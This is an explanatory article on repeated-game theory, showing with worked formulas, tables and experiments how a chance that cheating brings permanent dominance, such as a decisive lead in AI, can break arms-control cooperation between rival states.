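# Decisive strategic advantage and the breakdown of repeated-game cooperation between rivals

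## How rivals cooperate without an enforcer, and what a decisive strategic advantage is

Countries have no government above them, yet they make agreements with their rivals and often keep them. The standard explanation comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Rivals expect to deal with each other again, and whoever cheats now loses the other side's cooperation later. This works only if the victim will still be able to retaliate. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead in technology and power large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination, and a country that gained one by cheating would have little retaliation to fear. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect the technology to offer such a lead to whoever first develops it far enough, and they conclude that agreements to limit its development will not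 last.

### Two armed rivals

Suppose states A and B have agreed to limit a weapon. Every year, each state either keeps to the limit or builds in secret, without knowing what the other is doing. The payoffs below come from *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. A's payoff is listed first in each cell.

| | B keeps the limit | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
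| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the limit, A gets 3 for keeping it too and 5 for building. If B builds, A gets 0 for keeping the limit and 1 for building. So A does better by building, whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by keeping the limit.

This is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in early 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which had recruited mathematicians to think about military strategy, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997). The name comes from a later story in which a prosecutor tempts two prisoners to inform on each other. Arms races were an early application. Axelrod cites Lewis Fry Richardson's model of the arms race as essentially a prisoner's dilemma that competing nations play once a year with their military budgets.

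If states play the game only once, promises to keep the limit can't secure cooperation, because a state that has promised still does better by building. In the seventeenth century, Thomas Hobbes concluded more generally that cooperation needs a central authority with the power to impose it.

### What repetition changes

Now suppose A and B face the same choice every year, with no known last year. (If they knew which year was the last, neither state would have a reason to hold back in it, so neither would have a reason to hold back in the year before, and so on to the first.) Each state has to weigh this year's gain against what it could lose in later years.

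The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value today of one unit of payoff next year. It is below 1 partly because states are impatient and partly because their relationship may end before next year. If a state values next year's payoff at 95% of this year's, and there is a 10% chance that the two states' dealings will stop before then, δ is 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.86. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Nash treated a fixed chance of ending and a fixed interest rate as equivalent in his written comments on Flood and Dresher's early experiment.

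Nash also described the simplest threat that can sustain an agreement. Under this strategy, which game theorists call "grim", each state keeps the limit as long as the other does, but builds every year after a single violation. The threat is credible because once A expects B to build every year, A's best reply is to build as well, since returning to the limit alone would bring A 0 instead of 1.

Whether the threat is strong enough is a matter of arithmetic. Write C for the yearly payoff from mutual cooperation, D for the payoff in the first year of cheating, and N for the yearly payoff once cooperation has collapsed. In the table these are 3, 5 and 1. A state that always cooperates receives

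C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A state that cheats receives D once and N ever after:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN/(1 − δ).

Cooperation pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) turns that comparison into C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and solving for δ gives the standard condition:

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

With the numbers in the table, the threshold is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. A state that cheats gains 2 this year and loses 2 in every later year, so it will keep the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this year. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and cheating 14. At δ = 0.3, cheating is worth more, at about 5.4 compared with 4.3 for cooperation.

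As long as C is larger than N, the right-hand side stays below 1 however large D becomes. If the first-year gain rises from 5 to 1,000, the threshold rises to about 0.998, which is very demanding, but patient enough rivals would still meet it. Cooperation in this model can therefore survive any temptation that lasts for one year, but the model does not cover a gain that lasts forever.

The folk theorem generalises the result. If the players are patient enough and the game has no known end, they can sustain almost any average outcome that is possible in the game and leaves each player better off than the worst the others could force on it. According to Wikipedia's *Folk theorem (game theory)* (2022), the theorem got its name because game theorists widely knew the result in the 1950s although no one had published it; in 1971 James Friedman proved a stronger version, in which the players must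 be willing to carry out their threats when the time comes. The outcomes that players can sustain include bad ones. Two states that build every year, each because it expects the other to, are also in equilibrium, and Rasmusen (1992) showed that over any finite stretch of an endless game the theory rules out virtually no pattern of behaviour. The theorem therefore establishes that rivals can cooperate without an enforcer, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

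### Axelrod and the shadow of the future

Axelrod wrote that because the players may meet again, the future casts a shadow back upon the present. "The shadow of the future" has become the usual name for how much weight players give to expected later dealings when they decide what to do now.

Axelrod tested the idea with a computer tournament. Fourteen game theorists from psychology, economics, political science, mathematics and sociology each submitted a program for playing the repeated game. He paired every program with every other, with a copy of itself and with a program that moved at random. Each match ran for exactly 200 moves, with the payoffs in the table above. Two programs that cooperated throughout would score 600 points each, and two that never cooperated would score 200 each. The winner was the shortest entry, Anatol Rapoport's TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and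 then copies the other player's last move. It averaged 504 points a match. Axelrod published the results and invited new entries. He received 62 from six countries, and TIT FOR TAT won again.

In the first tournament, the eight best programs all either never cheated first or did so only in the last few moves. The best of the others averaged 401 points. One match shows how cheating backfired. A program called JOSS played TIT FOR TAT, except that a tenth of the time it cheated after the other side had cooperated. Against TIT FOR TAT, two such attempts started a chain of reprisals, and from move 25 on the two programs never cooperated at the same time. JOSS finished with 241 points to TIT FOR TAT's 236, well under half of what steady cooperation would have brought it.

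The grim strategy also took part, under the name FRIEDMAN, and came last of those eight. It is a poor rule for actual play because it never cooperates again once the other player has defected. It is still the right threat to use in the algebra because no punishment in the game is more severe. If permanent retaliation cannot sustain an agreement, milder retaliation cannot either.

All of this depends on Axelrod's explicit assumption that players cannot eliminate each other or leave the game. Each player can therefore still cooperate or defect on every move. A program that scored 0 instead of 3 on move 6 because the other side defected had the same options and payoffs on move 7. Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* states the assumption more generally, that the rules stay the same at each repetition and only the history grows.

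This is a fair description of many rivalries. Axelrod's best historical case is the trench warfare of the First World War, in which soldiers on both sides often held their fire, against orders, because the same small units faced each other for long periods and could retaliate for any attack. He thought the superpowers were in a comparable position. In a short adaptation of the book, he wrote that the basis of cooperation is "not really trust, but the durability of the relationship", and that the United States and the Soviet Union would have the necessary preconditions once they knew they would be dealing with each other indefinitely. He added that an arms control agreement is stable only if each side can detect violations before they accumulate to the point where the victim's response no longer deters.

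### Dominance and the end of the game

The rules can change if one rival gains a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined this as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

That is a demanding standard. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a would-be ruler may also have to be safe from every present and future attack. If two nuclear powers can each ruin the other, neither has a decisive advantage. The same entry notes that the standard depends on the circumstances, since a technology that would have let its owner conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today.

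An agent can also have such an advantage without using it. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one participant suggested that the United States may have been in this position just after 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs and could have attacked Soviet cities while it built more. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Whether any lead could meet Bostrom's definition today is also disputed.

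If the holder does use the advantage, and keeps it, the result may be a singleton, which Bostrom (2005) defined in *What is a Singleton?* as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". Such an agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and could effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, and so might a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, so a singleton need not be a dictatorship or come from conquest. But Bostrom thought one could plausibly arise if an agency gained a decisive lead through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, because it could then use its superiority to stop others from catching up. He added that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable.

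The possibility of a singleton matters most for the repeated game. A singleton would be the central authority that Hobbes called for, and Bostrom counts avoiding dangerous arms races among its benefits. But a rival that fears ending up under one can no longer count on having another move, as Axelrod's players always could.

### The claim about AI

The best-known version of this worry is in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *The free world must prevail*, he argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best human experts, would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares the resulting advantage to that of the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had a technological lead of perhaps 20 to 30 years and destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his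 figures, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to be as decisive, even against a rival with nuclear weapons, and thinks a lead of months might be enough if AI systems rapidly improve their successors.

He concludes from this that if the race is tight, any arms control equilibrium in the early phase around superintelligence "seems extremely unstable", because "breakout" is too easy. A state can break the agreement and sprint for a decisive lead before the others respond. Both the appeal of that lead and the fear that the other side will go for it first give states a reason to break out. *Nuclear fallacy*, published by the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, makes a similar argument based mostly on the fear. It argues that each side has a reason to launch an unfinished and unsafe system just to stop the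 other from launching one first.

Aschenbrenner accepts that arms control can sometimes work. He contrasts AI with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left each superpower with thousands of warheads. A superpower that cheated by rushing to build more would still have faced certain retaliation, and a newcomer with a few bombs could not have overpowered either side. He considers agreements fragile when they cut arsenals to very low levels or when technology is moving fast, because a small secret effort can then overturn the balance. He proposes that the United States and its allies first secure a comfortable lead, then offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear who will win.

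In the repeated game, whether Axelrod's optimism or Aschenbrenner's pessimism is right depends on four quantities. The first is q, the chance that a defection ends in permanent dominance before the rival can respond. It was close to zero in the arms control that Aschenbrenner calls stable, and he expects it to be high around superintelligence. The second is W, the yearly value of dominance to whoever achieves it, which is 10 in the running example. The third is C, the yearly payoff each side gets from cooperation, which is 3 in the example. C can change too, since an agreement is worth more to both sides if the race itself is dangerous. The fourth is N, the yearly payoff after a failed attempt at dominance, which is 1 if the rivals merely return to an arms race and far less if the attempt starts a war. The first-year gain D matters less, because a patient state gives one year little weight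 compared with all the years after it.

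## How a possible permanent win changes the condition for cooperation

The ordinary condition for cooperation, δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N), assumes that a state receives N in every year after it cheats. If cheating might bring permanent dominance, that assumption has to change.

Suppose A breaks the agreement this year while B keeps it. A still receives D this year. With probability q, A then achieves permanent dominance and receives W every year from next year on. Otherwise the attempt fails and A receives N every year. A's expected yearly payoff after the first year, E, is therefore

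E = qW + (1 − q)N.

Cheating is now worth D + δE/(1 − δ), while cooperation is still worth C/(1 − δ). Multiplying both by (1 − δ) shows that cooperation pays if

C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δE.

The right-hand side is a weighted average of D and E. As δ approaches 1, the weight on D shrinks to nothing, so a very patient state only has to compare C with E. It will keep the agreement if C ≥ qW + (1 − q)N, which rearranges to

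q ≤ q* = (C − N)/(W − N).

The critical probability is the chance of success at which attempting dominance and cooperating have the same expected payoff for A. In the running example, A receives 3 a year from cooperation (C), 10 if its attempt succeeds (W) and 1 if it fails (N). Compared with cooperation, A gains 7 a year from success and loses 2 a year from failure, so the critical probability is 2/9, or about 0.22.

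If q is above 2/9, E is above 3. Since D is 5, any average of D and E is also above 3, so no discount factor can sustain the agreement. If q is below 2/9, the agreement can be sustained when δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − E), which is 2/(4 − 9q) with these payoffs.

| Chance that cheating brings permanent dominance (q) | Expected yearly payoff after the first year (E) | Discount factor needed for cooperation |
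|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| 0.10 | 1.90 | 0.65 |
| 0.15 | 2.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.20 | 2.80 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 3.25 | none is enough |

The table uses invented payoffs to illustrate the formula, so it is not evidence about real states. In the table, the required discount factor rises slowly at first and then steeply as q increases. A state with a discount factor of 0.86 would keep the agreement at q = 0.15 and break it at q = 0.20.

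In the formula, q is the chance that A succeeds on the first try or any later one. If A could try every year with a 10% chance of success each time, and B could not stop it, A would have about a 65% chance of succeeding within ten years. So a low chance of success in any one year is reassuring only if B can respond after the first attempt.

Relative power can also shift over time. Wiseman (2016), in *When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?*, studied firms that can permanently bankrupt each other and found a threshold much like q*. Very patient firms cannot keep prices high together if the monopoly profit, multiplied by a firm's chance of winning a price war, exceeds an equal share of the profit from colluding. In the notation used here, collusion fails when q is above C/W, which is the value of q* if failure leaves the attacker with nothing. Firms in the model gain and lose financial strength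 and can wait for the best time to attack, so the relevant q is a firm's chance of winning when it is strongest and its rivals are weakest. If the same holds for states, an agreement needs q to be below q* not only today but also at the most tempting moment either side expects.

Rivals can restrain themselves partially, although the running example treats restraint as all or nothing. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can cooperate by limiting their arms, but only as far as a "war constraint" allows. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (2024) also uses an endlessly repeated game in which states choose their arms, and finds that a shift from extreme defensive advantage to extreme offensive advantage moves the game out of its peaceful equilibrium. Both models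 suggest that rivals may be able to keep a modest agreement where a deeper one would make attack too attractive.

The claim that a decisive advantage makes the shadow of the future vanish combines three separate effects. The victim of cheating may be unable to punish it. A side that values its future now has a reason to cheat, because the winner keeps its gains. And if both sides expect a decisive moment to come anyway, they have fewer years in which to benefit from cooperation.

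### When the victim can no longer punish

Setting W to 3 instead of 10 isolates the effect of losing punishment, because dominance is then worth no more than cooperation. A state that cheats successfully then escapes punishment but gains nothing else after the first year. E becomes 1 + 2q, and the discount factor needed for cooperation is 2/(4 − 2q).

At q = 0.20 this comes to 0.56, slightly above the ordinary 0.50. At q = 0.90 it is 0.91, the same as the requirement at q = 0.20 when dominance is worth 10. Patient enough rivals could keep the agreement at any q below 1, because a defector would still face some chance of being punished forever. In this example, then, cooperation becomes harder mainly because of how much dominance is worth.

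Wiseman describes a case like this among firms. Two sellers sit at opposite ends of a market, and each can charge the monopoly price to the nearer half of the customers. A firm that eliminated the other would keep selling to the same half at the same price. It would gain nothing from its rival's exit, so the chance of winning a price war gives it no reason to start one.

The punishment can also become harder to define. Grim retaliation works only if, once both sides are competing, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone. *Oligopolistic Equilibrium and Financial Constraints* (Beviá, Corchón and Yasuda, 2015) examines two firms that disappear if they can't meet their financial obligations. In some cases, a firm in ordinary competition would have a reason to ruin the other, so ordinary competition is no longer an equilibrium and the firms can't use it as the threat behind their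 agreement. The running example avoids this by assuming that a failed attempt leads to an arms race neither side can win. If either side could still win the race, N would have to include the chances of victory and defeat, and might be well above or below 1.

### When the winner's future favours cheating

In the ordinary repeated game, patience discourages cheating because every year after a player cheats is bad. If cheating might win a permanent prize, some of those years could be very good, so patience no longer always discourages it.

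Sufficiently patient rivals can keep cooperating even when defection offers a first-year gain of 1,000, provided it brings no chance of dominance. But if defection offers a first-year gain of only 5 and a 25% chance of receiving 10 a year for ever, no discount factor is high enough to sustain cooperation. The value of a one-year gain doesn't depend on patience, so the value of cooperation, which grows with patience, eventually exceeds it. The value of permanent dominance also grows with patience. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 30 and dominance from next year on is worth 90; at δ = 0.99, they are worth 300 and 990.

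Suppose cheating were certain to bring ten years of dominance at 10 a year, but the victim then recovered and both sides received 1 a year for ever. A state with a discount factor of 0.9 would cheat, since its discounted average payoff would be about 6.7 a year. At 0.99 the average would be only about 1.9, less than the 3 it gets from cooperation, so it would cooperate. The dividing line is at about 0.98. Very patient rivals could therefore cooperate even if cheating were certain to succeed for a decade, but not if it had a 25% chance of succeeding for ever.

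Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens (2023), in *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace*, find a similar divide between permanent and temporary elimination in a model of two armed states. A win can also be temporary because a new rival takes the loser's place. In Rosenthal and Spady (1989), *Duopoly with Both Ruin and Entry*, a new firm immediately replaces any firm that goes under. Ruining a rival isn't necessarily attractive, because the newcomer may be a tougher opponent. For states, W is the value of lasting dominance only if the winner can suppress future challengers as well as its present rival.

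### When both sides expect a decisive moment

Cooperation can also suffer before either state cheats, if both believe that some technology will eventually settle their rivalry whether or not they keep their agreement. How much it suffers depends on whether they know when that will happen.

If both sides know the rivalry will end after year ten, their agreement unravels backwards from year ten to year one, as it does in any game with a known last year.

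This argument holds only if the outcome after the decisive date doesn't depend on how the states behaved before it. If each state expected the winner to treat a former rival better for having kept the agreement, their conduct even in year ten would have consequences, and cooperation might last to the end.

The argument also assumes that each side reasons backward from the end and expects the other to do the same. *Reputation and Repeated Games* points out that constant defection is not the best reply to every strategy an opponent might follow in a game with a known end. A player that expects its opponent to cooperate for a while may do better by cooperating too. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) analyses 7,668 ten-round games played by AI language models. Some models still cooperated most of the time when the other side could no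 longer punish defection, while others defected near the end or throughout. These results are little evidence of what governments would do with dominance at stake, but they show that a known final round does not always stop cooperation.

An uncertain date is much less damaging. Let h be the chance that the decisive moment comes before the next year begins. Like any other chance that the rivals' dealings end, h lowers the discount factor. In the ordinary condition, δ(1 − h) takes the place of δ:

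δ(1 − h) ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the running example the right-hand side is 0.5. If δ is 0.9, cooperation survives as long as h is no higher than about 0.44, which corresponds to an average wait of two and a quarter years for the decisive moment. At h = 0.20, the moment has about a two-thirds chance of arriving within five years, but δ(1 − h) is 0.72, well above the threshold, so expecting a decisive moment fairly soon doesn't by itself give these rivals enough reason to cheat.

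The danger grows when a state can also try to win early by cheating. Suppose that a state that achieves dominance this way continues to receive 10 a year after the decisive moment. If neither state has done so, each receives 1 a year from that moment on, whatever it did before. With δ at 0.9, the total value of cheating is 14 + 81q regardless of h, but the value of cooperating falls as h rises.

| Yearly chance of the decisive moment (h) | Average wait in years | Total value of cooperating | Highest q at which the agreement holds |
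|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no end expected | 30.0 | 0.198 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 20.5 | 0.081 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 17.1 | 0.039 |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 15.4 | 0.017 |
| 0.44 | 2.3 | 14.0 | almost 0 |

The figures are again only an illustration, and they depend on what the states expect after the decisive moment. But they show that two modest risks can together break an agreement that would survive either one alone. A 10% yearly chance of a decisive moment is harmless if cheating can't bring dominance. At this discount factor, a 10% chance that cheating succeeds is also harmless if no decisive moment is coming.

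Uncertainty about the date can sustain cooperation only if it is also open-ended. If both sides know that the moment will come within ten years, but not in which year, they know that year ten would be the last, and both will build if they reach it. Neither then has a reason to hold back in year nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year, as it does when the date is known.

### Why the folk theorems no longer guarantee cooperation

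The ordinary folk theorem covers games that stay the same at each repetition, but rivals' arsenals and technology change, partly because of what the rivals do. Game theorists model this with stochastic games, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A stochastic game is in one of several conditions, called states. The current state determines the payoff from each action, and the players' actions influence which state comes next. The running example has three states: the rivals are still contending, A is dominant, or B is dominant.

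Folk theorems exist for many such games. Dutta (1995) proved one in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games* and argued that it showed stochastic and ordinary repeated games to be fundamentally alike when players are very patient. Hörner, Sugaya and colleagues (2009, final version 2011) extended the result in *Recursive Methods in Discounted Stochastic Games* to players who see only imperfect public signals of each other's actions. Under the conditions of these theorems, the conclusion of the ordinary folk theorem also holds in games whose state changes.

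Both theorems require that the starting state of the game not affect what very patient players can achieve in the long run. One way to guarantee this is to assume that the game is irreducible. *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Fudenberg and Yamamoto, 2009) uses a version of irreducibility in which no single player can stop the others from eventually bringing the game to any state with some positive probability. In such a game, a country that cheats may gain an advantage, but its rival always has some chance of undoing it.

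This requirement keeps punishment available. Suppose A's cheating gives it a ten-year lead. If B can later restore the balance, B will still be able to reward or punish A, and a very patient A gives the ten years little weight compared with everything that follows. Yamamoto (2014), in *Stochastic Games with Hidden States*, explains more generally that players can reward and punish each other flexibly because the payoffs available in the long run don't depend on where they start.

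Permanent dominance breaks this requirement because it is an absorbing state, meaning that once the game reaches it, the game stays there whatever the players do. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2018) formally defines an absorbing game in a way that closely matches the running example. In each round, the players' actions determine their payoffs and a probability of absorption. If absorption occurs, the payoffs are fixed for all later rounds. Otherwise, the players face the same choice again. In the running example, q is the probability of absorption when A cheats, and W is A's payoff afterwards.

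Once A is dominant, B can never regain a position from which it could punish A or bargain for equal treatment. If B had won, their positions would be reversed, so what each can achieve in the long run depends on which state the game is in. Renault and Ziliotto (2014), in *Hidden Stochastic Games and Limit Equilibrium Payoffs*, note that the assumptions behind these folk theorems rule out games with several absorbing states that have different equilibrium payoffs. The two possible victories create such a game. Fudenberg and Yamamoto add that any game played once can be described as the first period of an endless game with an absorbing state. An endless horizon therefore does not help sustain cooperation if one move can settle everything that follows.

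The theorems give sufficient conditions for cooperation to be possible, so the failure of those conditions does not prove that rivals will fail to cooperate. In the running example, the two victories are absorbing states at any q above zero, but patient rivals can still keep the agreement as long as q is below 0.22.

A possible permanent win removes the general guarantee that sufficiently patient players can sustain cooperation. Renault and Ziliotto give an example in a small game with four absorbing states. At the start, player 1 can take a safe payoff of 1/2 a round for ever, leaving player 2 with nothing, or pass the choice to player 2, who has a similar safe option. If both decline, they can share a total of 1 a round, but only if player 1 takes all of it for a while and then player 2 takes all of it permanently. Each demands at least half of the total value, so the handover must come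 when player 1 has received exactly half. It can come only between rounds, so this works at discount factors such as 0.5, 0.71 and 0.79, but not at those in between, where player 1 takes the safe payoff at once. However patient the players become, equal sharing keeps appearing and disappearing as an equilibrium. This no longer happens if the players have a device that can coordinate their moves during the game.

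More frequent moves can also help, even if the players are no more patient. In *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes*, Pęski and Wiseman (2015) shorten the time between moves but keep the players' impatience fixed and changes of state just as rare. The players can then respond to each other many times before the state changes. Pęski and Wiseman prove a folk theorem for this setting, even though the outcomes that players can sustain usually depend on the starting state.

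## When caring more about the future makes conflict more likely

In the running example, a state that cheats gains immediately, because D is 5 and C is 3. Impatient states are therefore always tempted, and patience either helps to keep the agreement or makes no difference. But a bid for dominance can instead bring a loss at first, for instance if it requires a war that destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over. Some economists have argued that in such cases impatient rivals stay at peace and patient ones fight.

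Under the modified condition for cooperation, C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δE, caring more about the future can make a state more likely to fight. Suppose the first year of an attempt brings A only 1 instead of 5, and the attempt has a 30% chance of success, so E is 3.7. If A's discount factor is 0.5, the attempt is worth an average of 2.35 a year, and A prefers the 3 it gets from cooperation. If A's discount factor is 0.9, the attempt is worth 3.43 and A goes ahead. States now fight if their discount factor is above about 0.74.

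Patience thus supports an agreement when cheating brings gains at first and losses later, and undermines it when the order is reversed. Even in the second case, if q is below the critical probability of 0.22, the later years are also worth less than 3 on average, so no state would make the attempt, however patient it was.

### Why both sides may choose a costly fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so it is often explained as the result of a mistake, such as underestimating the enemy. In *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* (2000), the economists Michelle Garfinkel and Stergios Skaperdas show how war can happen without one. Both sides in their model know everything relevant and can divide the prize in any way they like. If only the present counted, they would always settle, since a fight wastes part of the prize. But whoever wins today is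 also stronger tomorrow, so settling means giving up the chance of a lasting advantage. War therefore becomes more likely as the two sides care more about the future.

*Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014) gives a simpler version with no fixed end. Two rivals compete every period for a prize worth Y and spend e_A and e_B on arms. If they settle, they share the prize but have to keep arming, because each side's share depends on how well it would do in a fight. Fighting destroys an amount L of that period's prize. The winner then receives the whole prize in every later period and no longer needs arms, while the loser receives nothing.

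For the two sides taken together, a fight therefore costs L once. Peace costs e_A + e_B in every later period, which is worth δ(e_A + e_B)/(1 − δ) today. They settle if the cost of peace is no larger than the cost of fighting, or

δ ≤ L/(e_A + e_B + L).

Whether peace can hold depends on the two sides' combined payoff, because either side can pay the other to keep the peace. Some payment makes both better off if peace leaves more to share than a fight does, but no payment can satisfy both if it leaves less.

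Suppose the prize is 100, each side spends 30 on arms and a fight destroys 30. The threshold discount factor is then 30/90, or one third. With a discount factor of 0.75, peace is worth 80 to each side and an even chance of winning the fight is worth 155. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, where each side would like the other to hold back, both sides here would rather fight, even though each has a 50% chance of losing everything.

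This result depends on the rivals being unable to make a binding agreement about arms. If they could cut spending to 5 each, the threshold would rise from one third to three quarters. McBride and Skaperdas argue that the usual threat of retaliation can't sustain disarmament here, because a side that loses is no longer there to retaliate. The model supports them in the extreme case of complete disarmament, which would give each side 50 a period. With W at 100 and N at 0, the critical probability q* would be 0.5, and a state that secretly armed against an unarmed rival would presumably have a better than even chance of winning. The argument is weaker for partial reductions that leave both sides able to defend themselves.

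A second assumption is that the winner no longer needs to spend on arms. If it still had to spend 30 a period to hold off newcomers, the threshold would be one half instead of one third. If it had to spend 60, as much as the two rivals had spent between them, fighting would never be worthwhile. The war does not have to be decided in a single battle, however. McBride and Skaperdas report that in their earlier work the main results also held when a side dropped out only after losing a series of smaller conflicts.

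### Why an armed peace can undermine itself

So far the level of arms has been fixed, but rivals that care more about the future may also arm more. In *Can the Shadow of the Future Harm Cooperation?* (1996), Skaperdas and Constantinos Syropoulos show that rivals put more resources into the contest as the discount factor rises, because today's arms help to decide who benefits later. Their model leaves out settlement, so it doesn't compare war with peace.

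McBride and Skaperdas combine the two effects in an extension of their model. Each side chooses how much to spend on arms, and its chance of winning depends on how its spending compares with the other's. If a fight destroys half the prize, raising the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.95 more than doubles each side's spending. Greater patience then makes peace less attractive both by increasing yearly arms spending and by giving that spending more weight. If the odds of winning are also directly proportional to spending, the rivals settle only when the discount factor is below about 0.44.

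Political scientists reached a related conclusion while debating what states want. In the 1980s, some argued that states cooperate whenever both gain, while others replied that a state will refuse a bargain that helps its rival more. Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explains why a state might refuse such a bargain even if it cares only about its own gains. If fighting would do so little harm that force is a real option, a rival that gains more now can use its advantage to impose a loss later. If war would be too damaging, the rival can't exploit its advantage in this way, and cooperation becomes possible again.

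Axelrod's tournament left out the danger Powell describes, because falling behind on points never made a program easier to defeat. Two states could ignore a gap in gains only if they were confident that neither could turn it into military strength.

Fearon adds a feedback loop to the limit that his "war constraint" places on cooperation. In his model, states use arms to deter attack or take territory, but arms also influence how the two states resolve their other disputes. A state that arms to deter its rival has less left to enjoy in peacetime, so it values the status quo less. That makes it more willing to attack, which gives the rival a reason to arm. In a correction to the paper, Fearon states that when the two states compete over these other disputes and choose their arms at the same time, one state tends to arm more if the other values territory more.

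This differs from the usual account of the security dilemma, in which two states that are content with their borders arm because each is unsure whether the other is content too. In Fearon's model, the waste comes from the act of arming. In the running example, if the cost of deterrence lowers C from 3 to 2, the critical probability falls from 2/9 to 1/9, so a state that would have passed up a 15% chance of dominance when C was 3 would now take it.

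### What people do when a fight settles everything

McBride and Skaperdas tested their model with 72 subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each match, a computer paired two subjects and showed them the chance that the match would continue after each round. This chance, which serves as the discount factor, was 0, 0.5 or 0.75. Each subject then chose once between "split" and "flip", with the payoffs used above. If both chose to split, each received 20 points in every round. If either chose to flip, the computer picked a winner at random. The winner received 40 points in the first round and 100 in each later one, while the loser lost 30 points in the first round and received nothing after that.

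| Chance of another round | Average payoff if both split | Average payoff if either flips | Share of choices to flip | Share of matches in which both split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 | 27% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 40 | 55 | 63% | 13% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 155 | 66% | 8% |

In all three sessions, subjects flipped much more often when the probability of a future was 0.5 or 0.75 than when it was zero. Between 0.5 and 0.75, flipping rose from 51% to 73% in the first session but stayed about level in the other two, even though the average gain from flipping grew from 15 points to 75. Of the 72 subjects, 39 flipped more often at both of the higher probabilities than at zero, as the model predicts. Five never flipped and three always did.

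Pedro Dal Bó had used the same three probabilities in 2005 in an experiment on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and his subjects cooperated more when another round was more likely. A higher chance of another round can therefore increase cooperation in one game and conflict in another.

The experiment tests less than this comparison might suggest. Subjects made a single choice in each match, and it applied to every later round. They couldn't threaten, retaliate, gradually build trust or agree to spend less on arms. The experiment shows that many people will take a gamble when its expected payoff rises above that of a safe alternative, but not whether patient rivals could find a way to avoid the gamble if they had the chance to look for one.

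### When one side expects to grow weaker

In McBride and Skaperdas's model, the rivals are equally strong and expect to stay that way if they don't fight. Rivals may fight for a different reason when one side is about to lose its advantage, as in preventive war. Tingley (2011) tested a model of this kind, proposed by Fearon in 1995, in *The Dark Side of the Future*.

Two players, A and B, divide a resource worth 1 in every round. A proposes a division, and B accepts it or fights. A fight reduces each player's payoff by 0.2, and the winner gets the whole resource for as long as the game lasts. B has a 70% chance of winning a fight in the first round but a 30% chance from the second round on. A would like to promise B generous terms in later rounds, but B knows that A will have no reason to keep the promise once B's chance of winning has fallen.

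In the model, if there is a 70% chance of another round each time, fighting at once is worth about 2.13 to B, while the share of later rounds it can expect if it waits is worth only 0.56. To prevent a fight, A would have to give B about 1.57 in the first round, but only 1 is available, so B rejects every first-round offer. If the chance of another round is 30%, fighting is worth 0.80 and waiting 0.07, so B accepts a first-round offer of 0.73 or more.

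Conflict here depends partly on how much A can pay at once. If A could borrow against its future share, it could compensate B and both would be better off. In McBride and Skaperdas's model, war can occur without such a limit on payments. They put more emphasis on the fact that the costs of arms and fighting decide between war and peace in their model, whereas the players in models like Fearon's don't arm at all.

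Tingley recruited 36 students for each of the two probabilities and had them play the series of pairings twice. The overall difference was modest. Rejection rates barely differed in the first series. In the second, subjects rejected 63% of first-round offers when another round was likely and 51% when it was not, a difference that just misses the conventional standard for statistical significance (p = 0.08, one-sided).

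The effect is clearer for generous offers. When A offered at least 0.7, subjects in the second series rejected 61% of offers if another round was likely and 35% if it was not. This is the better comparison because, when another round is unlikely, the model predicts that B will accept only offers of about 0.7 or more. Many of A's offers were too low for B to accept under either condition. With a 30% chance of another round, A's offers averaged 0.56 in the first series and 0.63 in the second, while the model predicts 0.73.

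Even so, behaviour was far from the prediction that B would reject all such offers in one condition and none in the other. Tingley attributes the stronger results in the second series to learning. He also ran the experiment in a game theory class, where students who had already heard a lecture on repeated games were about 9 percentage points more likely to reject a first-round offer. The margin of error ran from 5 points less likely to 25 points more likely, so this result adds little evidence.

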